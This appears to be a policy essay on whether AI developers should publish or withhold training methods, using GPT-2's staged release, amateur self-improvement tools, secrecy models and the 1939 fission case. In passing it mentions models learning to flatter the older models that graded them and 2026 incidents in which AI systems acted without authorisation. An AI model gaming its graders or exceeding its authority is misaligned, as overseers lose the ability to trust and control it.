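Bostrom considers a policy in which a project publishes freely while advanced AI is far off and stops when the danger is close. Most of its early work would have spread by that point even if the project had kept it secret. But nobody can rely on a promise of openness that the project plans to withdraw, so the policy would do little to reassure people who fear a monopoly.

Delaying disclosure can give others time to prepare, even if the information later comes out. In 2011 an American advisory board asked scientists to remove details from a paper on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. Leading researchers paused such work for a year while officials reviewed safety standards, and *Science* eventually published the paper.

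### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model in February, along with a technical paper and a much smaller version for researchers. The company withheld the full model, its training data and its training code because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work.

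*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. It released a version with 124 million parameters (weights) in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. In the meantime, OpenAI gave four research organisations early access to larger versions. They either signed a non-commercial agreement or used the model through a secure interface.

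In that time, the partners and OpenAI's own staff found two things that made the full model look more dangerous. At Cornell, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. Programs for detecting machine-written text had accuracy rates in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a useful detector would need at least 99.9 percent.

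OpenAI watched online forums and found people discussing misuse but no significant attempts at it. Those people showed little technical understanding, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the interest to media coverage of the original announcement. They also note that governments and skilled criminals are much harder to observe.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Nobody had yet released a full-size model. Connor Leahy, then at the Technical University of Munich and later the head of Conjecture, had planned to publish his own copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. By the time OpenAI released the full model, it no longer thought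 secrecy would stop a determined group.

Many academics had disliked the policy from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only for publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can't continue sustainably unless developers consider how people might misuse their models. The lack of visible harm fits the critics' view that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but it could also mean that the delay helped. We can't tell which, because we don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

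GPT-2 is an imperfect guide to self-improvement research because OpenAI published the method and withheld the trained model. Publishing the method made it much easier for others to build their own model. Researchers can also study a small language model before releasing a larger one. A training method is harder to release in stages, because a description of how it works on a small model may be enough to use it on a large one. A developer could instead grant access in stages, by letting outsiders run the method on the developer's computers.

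Selective disclosure requires good security. Stability AI first let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online without releasing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### A hypothetical disclosure decision

Suppose a team at an AI company finds a training loop that halves the cost of each new model generation. If the halving continues, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $50 million after one generation, about $3 million after five, and less than $100,000 after ten. If each generation takes six months, a competitor who gets the method a year late is two generations behind and pays four times as much for the same model.

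Wasil and colleagues suggest that someone from each of a company's technical safety, governance and security teams review a decision like this. In their questionnaire, researchers imagine that the release led to a catastrophe and work out how it might have happened. In this case, a less careful developer might adopt the loop and produce new models faster than it can test them. The questionnaire also covers whether partial disclosure would bring most of the benefits.

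| Part of the work | Who sees it, and when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the loop and who can stop it | Everyone, immediately | Outsiders can judge the company's safeguards without learning how to build the loop |
| Tests for faults that pass from one model to the next | Everyone, immediately | Other developers can use them on their own systems |
| Failures during training | Everyone, after a check for clues to the design | Others can avoid the same mistakes |
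| The fact that training costs are falling unusually fast | Everyone, in general terms, after a few months | The public can prepare, but competitors get less guidance |
| The exact saving and the forecast | Government officials and outside evaluators, immediately | They need the figures to judge how urgent the risk is |
| How the loop works | Two or three vetted safety groups, under supervision | They may find faults that the team missed |
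| The code and model weights | Nobody outside the company | Reviewers can run tests without taking a copy, and a leaked copy would save a careless developer most of the work |

Sharing the method with the safety groups makes a leak more likely. If 15 people at the company know how the loop works and 15 reviewers join them, the chance of a leak rises from 7 to 14 percent, assuming each person has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it. The added risk is worth taking if the reviewers have a reasonable chance of finding a serious fault, but inviting 200 people would be hard to justify.

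The team would also store a dated copy of the full paper and review the decision every six months with the outside groups. It might publish once someone had tested a good safeguard, or once other developers had published an equally powerful loop, rather than on a fixed date.

The company keeps using the loop in the meantime, so withholding the method also gives it a commercial advantage. The first round saves 50 million dollars. If the company spends all of it on a larger model, the delay will improve safety very little. The company would have a better case for keeping the method private if it promised to spend a share of the saving on testing and let the evaluators check that it did.

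### Objections

This plan assumes the team can separate safety findings from clues to the method. Soares doubted this was easy, and described many alignment insights as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". Suppose the team reports that new models learned to flatter the older models that graded them. The warning is useful, but it also reveals that the loop uses older models as graders. The team could instead publish a general test for flattery and give the full account only to the vetted groups.

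That works for faults that many systems share. But Bostrom raises the possibility that an adequate way to control an advanced AI will depend on the details of that system. If so, outsiders couldn't use or check the safeguard without knowing much of the design, and the company would have to rely on the few groups it had trusted with the method.

Those groups could also become a cartel. Companies that share their best methods only with each other can pull ahead of everyone else and say they are doing it for safety. They may even believe it. Bostrom expects most groups to regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was similarly unequal. It let the leading powers keep their weapons while other members agreed not to seek them, but it partly made up for this by offering those members civilian nuclear technology. Wasil and colleagues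 conclude that AI companies will find it easier to win acceptance for restrictions if they share what is clearly safe. They add that the nuclear bargain depended on being able to tell peaceful technology from dangerous technology, which is harder with a training method.

A company can reduce the risk of a cartel by sharing privately only with groups that don't sell AI, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests having a neutral "staged release board" choose the recipients, partly so that auditors who criticise a model need not fear losing access to it. The board could distribute only what the company admits to having, unless the law required the company to report its work to outside evaluators.

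Another objection is that announcing a result shows competitors where to look, even if the company hides the method. The company can reduce this effect by delaying the announcement and leaving out the exact saving, which the public doesn't need in order to understand that powerful models are becoming cheaper. Presentation also seems to matter. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it considered too dangerous to release, the publicity itself prompted people to discuss misuse.

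Sometimes even a vague announcement would give too much away, because competitors mainly lack the knowledge that such a loop is possible. The team would then have to limit disclosure to officials, evaluators and the vetted groups. The public would learn no more than if the company had withheld everything, but a few outsiders would know what the company had built and could object to its use.

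## Could amateurs do harm with a published method?

A team that publishes a method can't choose its readers, and some will be amateurs, meaning individuals or small groups without the computing power, staff or safety controls of a frontier developer. The main worry about them is again carelessness. A student who wants a better coding assistant might run a published loop over a weekend, open up its network access because the restrictions keep causing errors, and never read the logs. The loop could produce a dangerous system even though the student meant no harm.

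The system could also do harm without bad intentions. The Singularity Institute thought the plausible danger from AI was indifference rather than malice, because people need scarce resources to survive and an AI might use them for something else.

Careless people are also far more common than malicious ones. Suppose 1,000 amateurs can run a dangerous method. If one person in a million would use it to cause a catastrophe on purpose, the chance that the group includes such a person is about 1 in 1,000. If one in a hundred would run it without adequate precautions, the group would include about ten such people. These rates are invented, but everyday experience suggests that carelessness is much more common than the intent to kill.

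### Mad science and easy nukes

Yudkowsky expressed the worry as a joke, Moore's Law of Mad Science. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes a version in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The name plays on Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction about the number of transistors on a chip.

The serious claim behind the joke is that technology keeps lowering the intelligence needed to do harm. Even a slow fall in that threshold would greatly increase the number of people who meet it. IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about one person in 740 scores above 145 and one in 44 scores above 130. At Yudkowsky's rate of one point every 18 months, the threshold would fall from 145 to 130 in 22.5 years, and about 17 times as many people would then meet it.

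Nobody has data to support that rate or any other. The Effective Altruism Forum post *open problems in the law of mad science* takes the idea seriously but calls it "vague and imprecise". Its author asks whether the size of each drop and the time between drops are constant, and what they depend on, guessing economic growth. IQ may also be the wrong thing to measure. A commenter on Bruce Schneier's security blog, Schneier on Security (2015), thought resourcefulness mattered more. The commenter expected to find enough information online to build a nuclear bomb, but did not expect to obtain the materials.

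Yudkowsky's institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, and that solving it would take new insight and not just faster hardware. If so, the main barrier for amateurs with cheap computers would be the missing insight, and publishing a method would remove it. The industry has since come to depend on enormous computing clusters, which suggests that hardware matters more than the institute expected and that amateurs are somewhat less likely to do harm with a published method.

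Bostrom (2019) gives a more careful version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had required only some glass, a metal object and a battery.

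In this story, Szilard can't keep the secret for long. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without explaining the danger, which spreads the idea. A government ban on nuclear physics makes students wonder why, and some work it out. Scientists abroad discover the secret for themselves. Bostrom thinks hundreds of people might then each destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happens.

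A technology can devastate civilisation in this way, he argues, if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. He compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the project produces one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, but if it produces a germ that can kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. A self-improvement method would be like the germ only if a single amateur's run could grow beyond anyone's control. A run that makes a coding agent somewhat better and then stalls would be less harmful than even the bomb.

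A thought experiment can't show whether such a technology exists. Bostrom considers this an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the answer is no. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), was more doubtful that technology is moving towards easy nukes, and he warned of the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance as the remedy.

The people who destroy cities in Bostrom's story do it deliberately, but he also gives a real example of an accident, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, and 8 at most. The yield was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. An amateur would probably make worse predictions than a weapons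 laboratory, but the laboratory's expertise and money did not prevent the mistake.

The easy nukes scenario is also a weak argument for secrecy, because the secret gets out anyway. In the real world, the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium protects people much better than ignorance of how to build a bomb. The equivalent material for AI is computing power, which anyone can rent. Yudkowsky told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he couldn't see how any reasonable law could delay AI for very long on a planet where computers are already everywhere.

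### What an amateur would need

An amateur would need five things at once to do serious harm with self-improvement, and publishing the method supplies only one of them.

| Requirement | Who can supply it | What amateurs had in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A method that works | Researchers who publish | Several methods, all with modest gains |
| Compute | Companies that rent out processors by the hour | Enough for small models, far too little for frontier ones |
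| Engineering skill | Guides, shared code and coding agents | Enough to start a run, but perhaps not to notice one going wrong |
| A capable starting model | Developers who release open weights or sell access | Good models, but not the ones companies keep to themselves |
| A lack of safeguards | The amateur, by removing them or never adding any | Easy with open weights, harder with a model on a company's servers |

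A more efficient method needs less compute, and a better starting model needs less skill from its user. An amateur who lacks one of these requirements may be able to partly make up for it with another.

Open weights (model parameters that anyone can download and run) affect two rows of the table, because they supply the model and also remove the company that might have supervised its use. To reduce the risk from engineered germs, Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than letting customers buy their own synthesis machines. Similarly, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can refuse a request or notice a suspicious pattern, as Anthropic tried to do with its limits on AI research in Claude Fable 5. Downloading the weights is like buying the synthesis machine, because the user no longer has to go through a company that could refuse.

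### What small groups can already run

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the rewrites that score well on an automatic test. Google used it on its own computing infrastructure and on mathematics, and kept the code private. On 20 May 2025 a programmer published *OpenEvolve* (2025), an open version, and reported reproducing two of AlphaEvolve's results. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), designed to need fewer attempts, followed in September.

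The clearest cost figures come from a third open version, described in *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025). The program keeps several separate populations of candidate solutions. A language model edits a promising candidate, using its ancestors and a few other solutions as context. The program then runs the result in a sandbox and scores it. The best candidates occasionally spread from one population to another.

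One test was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the program passed AlphaEvolve's reported score after about 900 model calls, at a cost of roughly $6. With Google's Gemini 2.5 models, it needed about 400 calls and $35. The margin was tiny (2.63598 against 2.63586). The program matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems, but it did much worse on a problem from mathematical analysis, scoring at best 0.881 against AlphaEvolve's 0.961.

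Assumpção and colleagues also measured how much their refinements helped. A plainer version of the search needed more than twice as many evaluations to reach the same result with 26 circles, and with 32 circles it never matched AlphaEvolve's result. So an amateur gains something by reading about a better method, though in the easier case of 26 circles it saves only about half of a cost that was already very small.

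These programs can work on any code that a computer can score automatically, including code that trains a language model. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built a tool for this called autoresearch. Karpathy (2026) describes giving an AI agent a small training program and leaving it alone overnight. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, and keeps or discards the change. The tool needs a single graphics processor (GPU).

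Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped (Fortune, 2026). The changes also worked on a larger model, cutting the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model of this size takes roughly four hours to train on four Nvidia H100 processors. If each processor rents for $3 an hour, it costs $48 to train a model comparable to GPT-2, which OpenAI was afraid to release in 2019.

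Starting a run takes little skill. Karpathy designed the tool so that its user doesn't edit the Python code. The software company Red Hat (2026) ran 198 five-minute experiments on its own platform without human intervention, for a total of at least 16.5 hours of training. Red Hat sells the platform, so it had reason to make this look easy, but its instructions are short, and users can request a GPU with one line in a configuration file.

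Autoresearch also runs on older, cheaper hardware. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026) adapted it to a single RTX 3090, a graphics card made for video games, mainly by training and testing on smaller batches of text. They contrast this with a much larger system called FARS, which ran for 417 hours and wrote 166 research papers for $186,000, or about $1,120 each. They consider FARS unaffordable for the vast majority of researchers.

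### How much the method contributes

The most thorough independent test suggests that autoresearch gives amateurs more convenience than power. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran each of nine methods three times, for 24 hours per run on one GPU. Every method started from Karpathy's settings. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

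| What chose the changes | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Karpathy's starting settings) | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, editing the code | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, editing the code | 0.981 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, editing the code | 0.983 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing the code | 0.977 |
| A standard tuning program with no language model | 0.977 |
| A tuning program combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 |

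The method achieved nothing with the smallest model, which is good evidence that it also requires a capable starting model. With the best model, it improved the score by 1.4 percent, but a statistical tuning program of a kind available since 2011 did just as well by adjusting 14 settings. Combining the two worked best and scored about 0.977 even with the smallest model, though the tuning program chose most of the trials.

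The weaker language models did badly partly because they kept proposing changes that ran out of memory, even though they were shown which earlier attempts had failed that way. Stronger models made this mistake less often. Anthropic and Google have since released more capable models, so the comparison may already be out of date. The test also covers only one small model and one narrow task.

### Whether the gains compound

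Karpathy's 20 changes added up, meaning he could use all of them together. Improvements compound when each one also makes the next easier to find. An amateur's run could get out of control only if its gains compounded, or at least continued for a long time.

So far the agents' gains seem to level off. Shen and colleagues found that a single agent makes moderate progress but "plateaus quickly" once it has tried the obvious changes. Three agents working separately, with a coordinator to merge their best ideas, gained more at the start. Ferreira and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement after 300 trials. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents working on the same kind of task with one H100 produced a chain of seven accepted improvements from three different directions (faster training steps, a larger model and a better training procedure).

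Karpathy later reported a second round that cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 1.80 hours to 1.65. The first round had made training 12 percent faster, and the second made it 9 percent faster. If each later round's gain were also about three-quarters of the one before, training would never become more than about 1.6 times as fast as at the start. Two rounds are far too few to establish a trend, and Karpathy had helped the agent in the second by telling it to look for ideas in another public project.

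*AlphaResearch* (2025) gives some evidence on the other side. Its system was only slightly ahead of ShinkaEvolve at first, and its lead grew over 1,000 attempts. But a growing lead on fixed problems, which is what it was solving, is not a sign that the system has become better at improving itself.

The design of these systems is another reason to expect a plateau. In autoresearch, the agent that does the research edits the training code for a model with about 50 million parameters, which could not edit that code itself. The agent runs on a far larger model that somebody else trained, so it stays the same however good the small model gets. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to a closed loop because its agents rewrite themselves, but its language models don't change either. To close the loop completely, an amateur would have to retrain the model that does the research, and the cost of compute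 would then become a serious obstacle.

### How quickly the cost could fall

That obstacle may shrink, because training gets cheaper as researchers find more efficient techniques. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, the time for a cost to fall from $C_0$ to $C_1$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/C_1)}{\ln g}$$

Suppose a dangerous method needs $100 million of compute today. If efficiency triples every year, the same run will cost $1 million in about 4.2 years. If efficiency increases sixfold every year, the cost will fall to $1 million in about 2.6 years. Both rates are assumptions.

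| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Years until the run costs $1 million | Years until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 |

A million-dollar run would still be too expensive for most individuals, but not for a small company or a rich hobbyist. A $10,000 run would cost less than half as much as a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine did in 2025. This is roughly Yudkowsky's joke with dollars in place of IQ points, which makes it possible to check.

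The calculation assumes that every efficiency gain reaches amateurs, but they benefit only from techniques that somebody has published, leaked or rediscovered. If efficiency improves sixfold a year but frontier developers keep half of the gains private, measured on a log scale, everyone else gets an improvement of about 2.4-fold a year, and the wait for the $1 million run rises from 2.6 years to 5.1. This is one of the better arguments for withholding, as long as developers withhold many techniques and not just one.

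The estimate also leaves out two things that make the real wait longer. An amateur has to pay for failed attempts as well as the run that works, and nobody knows whether a technique found on a small model will help with a very large one. Karpathy's changes carried over from one small model to another, which is encouraging for him but covers only a small part of the range of model sizes.

Cheaper hardware and open weights would both shorten the wait. An amateur who starts from a released model pays only to improve it, not to train it. For methods that can start from a released model, the $100 million starting figure may be far too high.

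Frontier systems also improve in the meantime. By the time $1 million buys what $100 million buys today, a developer that still spends $100 million gets what $10 billion would buy today, so the amateur is no closer to the frontier than before. How much this helps depends on the harm, since defenders with far better AI may repair software flaws in time but still be too slow to produce and distribute a vaccine. An amateur with today's frontier system would therefore be less dangerous in a few years than now, but might still be a serious danger.

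### The record so far

The serious AI incidents of 2026 came from well-resourced developers, so some people think amateurs are the wrong group to worry about. The usual answer, that amateurs have not yet had the means, seems right, if incomplete. Without the means, amateurs would have a clean record however careless they were, so their record is weak evidence of what they would do with stronger systems.

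Scale also distorts the comparison. An amateur running one agent day and night would need about 82 years to match one day's work by Anthropic's 30,000 agents. Even if agents went wrong equally often everywhere, incidents would appear at large companies first.

In the developers' incidents, AI systems did things the companies had not authorised, even though the companies had security staff and monitoring. This is one reason to worry about amateurs, who would have fewer ways to notice or stop such behaviour in an equally capable system.

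Keeping methods away from amateurs would not have prevented any of the 2026 incidents, because the developers involved already had the methods, the models and the compute. A rule against publishing could only prevent a kind of harm that hasn't happened yet. Evidence from autoresearch and similar projects suggests that today's published methods are too weak to cause such harm, and that a better open model would help an amateur who wants to do damage more than a better method would.

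## How long does a withheld method stay secret?

Withholding a method from careless users helps only while the method stays secret, and secrecy can end even if the developer never publishes. A competitor may discover the same method, an employee may take it to a new job, or a spy may steal it. Outsiders may also work it out from a product, or start looking for it because they have heard that it works.

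### How secrets end

Security measures can't stop another developer from discovering a withheld method independently. Frontier developers run similar experiments on similar hardware, so several may be close to the same idea. The first to find it may never learn that a second has found it too, because the second has the same reasons to keep quiet.

How long a method stays secret depends partly on how easily a person can carry it away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, argues that methods are harder to guard than model weights. A company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its methods exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable methods are also the simplest. Experts at RAND's workshop thought the main idea of the transformer could have leaked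 through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

These experts worried more about people than about hacking. Former employees may not realise which parts of their knowledge belong to their old employer, and the experts thought even RAND's weakest type of attacker, one person with limited expertise, a few days and $1,000, could exploit them. A skilled questioner can also draw out details at a conference without the researcher noticing. Three of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also doubted that companies could keep their advantages secret.

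*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. The stolen material included custom hardware designs and software for training advanced AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that research-related intellectual property has been stolen from at least two frontier developers, and that there are probably many similar cases that have not been made public.

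A product can reveal some of the methods used to build it. Anyone who uses a model that reasons at length before answering can see roughly what to imitate, but a trick that makes training more stable may not be visible to users. Competitors can also train their own model on a product's answers, which is called distillation. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that distillation is not inherently nefarious. Google uses it to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its larger ones, and academics use it in research. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without revealing how the developer produced them, so a competitor could imitate a model built by a self-improvement loop without learning how the loop works.

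### A simple model

Suppose $n$ rivals each find a method at a rate of $r$ per year, and leaks occur at a rate of $\ell$ per year. If the rates are constant and the events are independent, the expected period of secrecy in years is

$$T=\frac{1}{nr+\ell}$$

With ten rivals, a discovery rate of 0.2 per rival per year and one leak a year, a method stays secret for an average of $1/(2+1)$ years, or four months. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates. A discovery rate of 0.2 means that a rival working alone would need five years on average. The leak rate would be about one a year if 100 people knew the method and each had a 1 percent chance per year of passing it on.

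The chance that the secret lasts at least $t$ years is $e^{-(nr+\ell)t}$. The table keeps each rival's discovery rate at 0.2.

| Rivals | Leaks per year | Expected secrecy | Chance of lasting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.4 months | Under 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 4 months | 5% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 5.3 months | 11% |
| 10 | 0 | 6 months | 14% |
| 5 | 1 | 6 months | 14% |
| 2 | 1 | 8.6 months | 25% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 18.5 months | 52% |

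With ten rivals, even perfect security adds only two months of secrecy, because a rival soon finds the method anyway. With two rivals, cutting leaks by three-quarters more than doubles the time a method is expected to stay secret. Security is therefore most useful for methods that few others are close to finding. Announcing a result can undo much of this benefit. If the announcement doubles each rival's discovery rate, the expected period of secrecy with ten rivals and one leak a year falls from four months to 2.4.

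The formula gives the time until one other group has the method, and the rest may take much longer to get it. If there are no leaks and nobody publishes, the first of ten rivals finds the method after six months on average, the fifth after 3.2 years and the last after 14.6 years. A developer could therefore stop being the only group with a method within months, while amateurs who could never discover it themselves went without it for years. In practice the later discoveries would probably come sooner, since rivals learn from other research and their AI tools improve.

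### The reproduction of OpenAI's reasoning models

The best-known recent case is OpenAI's o1-preview, a model announced on 12 September 2024 that works through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI hid those steps from users and did not publish the model's training method. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that about ten weeks after the announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview model that performed comparably and showed its reasoning.

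DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with the full model, R1, its weights and a technical report. In the company's own tests, R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* that researchers outside the leading companies had until then been working from "potentially misleading blog posts". The release gave them a recipe to follow four months after OpenAI's announcement.

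The recipe relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds before training. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that if the right answer is already among a model's 15 most likely answers, training can make it the most likely one. DeepSeek had a strong starting model, V3 Base, so it was well placed to use this method.

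R1 may also have benefited unintentionally from other companies' models. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that the web data used for V3 Base could have included answers written by models from OpenAI or other companies, but the company denies that R1 depended on them. Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he can't be completely sure, but that other groups' replications suggest the method works without such data.

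How long the secret lasted depends on when it began. In the online discussion *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024), one participant counts from August 2023, when OpenAI was already working on the approach internally. By that count, it would have lasted about 15 months until DeepSeek's preview and 17 until the recipe was published. Rumours circulated, but competitors could not tell how important the work was until OpenAI released o1-preview and they could try it themselves. The timing suggests that competitors learned the method much faster from the product than from the rumours, though DeepSeek may have started its own work before o1-preview came out.

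### Why a performance gap is a poor clock

Many people judge how long AI secrets last by how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of four months from January to late May 2026, compared with three months in an earlier estimate covering 2023 to October 2025. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and found the last date when the best model overall was not significantly better. When they required the open model to score higher, the average gap rose to six months.

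Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap also varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

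Even a perfect measurement of performance would not show how long methods stay secret. Suppose a developer finds a method in January and in July releases a model that uses it, and an open model matches that model in November. The performance gap is four months, but the secret may have lasted ten months, or only one if a competitor learned the method in February and spent the rest of the time gathering computing power. If the competitor used a different method, or distillation, the original method may still be secret.

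OpenAI expected to wait months before releasing a model that reached gold-medal level in a mathematics competition, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Competitors can also take a long time to match a model because training is expensive. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Meta's Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. The cost of training Llama may explain that delay as well as secrecy does.

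The gap between open and closed models may still be good evidence against large, long-lived secrets. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce", because open models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data. If closed developers had several secret methods that each made training many times more efficient, the gap would probably be wider. But this evidence covers only released models. A company that uses a new method only for internal research may show no sign of it for some time.

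### What a secret is worth and what it costs to protect

Algorithms account for a substantial part of AI progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, roughly a threefold improvement each year. The compute used to train frontier models grew about fivefold a year, so together the two multiplied effective compute by about 15 a year. On a log scale, about 40 percent of that increase came from algorithms and the rest from hardware and spending. This split is rough because the two growth rates come from different estimates.

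If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a competitor who missed four months of improvements could compensate with about 44 percent more compute. A competitor who lacked a single method that halves training costs would need twice the compute, or about eight months of average progress from other techniques. A method can therefore lose much of its value before a competitor discovers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some methods to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

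They describe five levels of protection, each meant to stop a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of added measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Intrusion detection | Very small |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; exit procedures for staff | Small |
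| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Compartments with code names; monitoring of staff behaviour; no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and state support | Separate encryption for each compartment; travel restrictions; reporting of relationships | Changes how the organisation works |
| 5 | 1,000 leading experts with several years and $1 billion | No remote work; living quarters on site; no staff shared between top compartments | Severe |

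Even for the fifth level, RAND's researchers say only that a system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. The experts they consulted mostly agreed about the basic measures but disagreed over whether the strictest ones were worth the burden on research.

To illustrate that drawback, they imagine a Dr Chen, who prepares training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different data. At the third level, she gets a summary that leaves out the recipe. At the fifth, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and her question passes through administrators before an answer comes back on a physical storage device. Automating AI R&D makes such restrictions even harder to maintain, because research agents are more useful when they can read code from across the company. RAND's researchers warn that a coding assistant with such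 access might reveal one compartment's methods to staff in another.

Companies may be doing too little even at the lower levels. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that protecting algorithmic secrets is likely more neglected than protecting weights, and suggests that governments may need to restrict publication of the most dangerous secrets. *AI Security Priorities* says that the background checks most technology companies use can't deal with foreign recruitment of insiders, and proposes something like security clearances. Both measures would reduce leaks, but neither would stop a rival from finding the method on its own.

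### The fission precedent

Physicists faced a similar problem in 1939. On 2 February, Leo Szilard wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. He warned that a nuclear chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and raised the possibility of not publishing. Experiments at Columbia University soon indicated that each fission released about two neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction conceivable.

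*Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in Situational Awareness that compares this episode with AI secrets, quotes two physicists' accounts of a later meeting with Niels Bohr. Edward Teller recalled urging Bohr to support continuing the research without publishing it, so that the Nazis would not learn the results. Bohr doubted that the Columbia data proved an explosive was possible.

Joliot-Curie's team had meanwhile sent its own neutron results to *Nature*, which printed them in March. Szilard and his colleagues asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers and cabled Paris to propose a joint delay. Joliot-Curie refused because he thought the news was already spreading and he could not count on every other laboratory to keep quiet. In April his team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, and the Columbia papers appeared too. That same month two Hamburg chemists, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm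 Groth, told the German war ministry that the new physics might produce an explosive far more powerful than any in use. The attempt at secrecy lasted about ten weeks and failed because one group refused to take part, as the unilateralist's curse describes.

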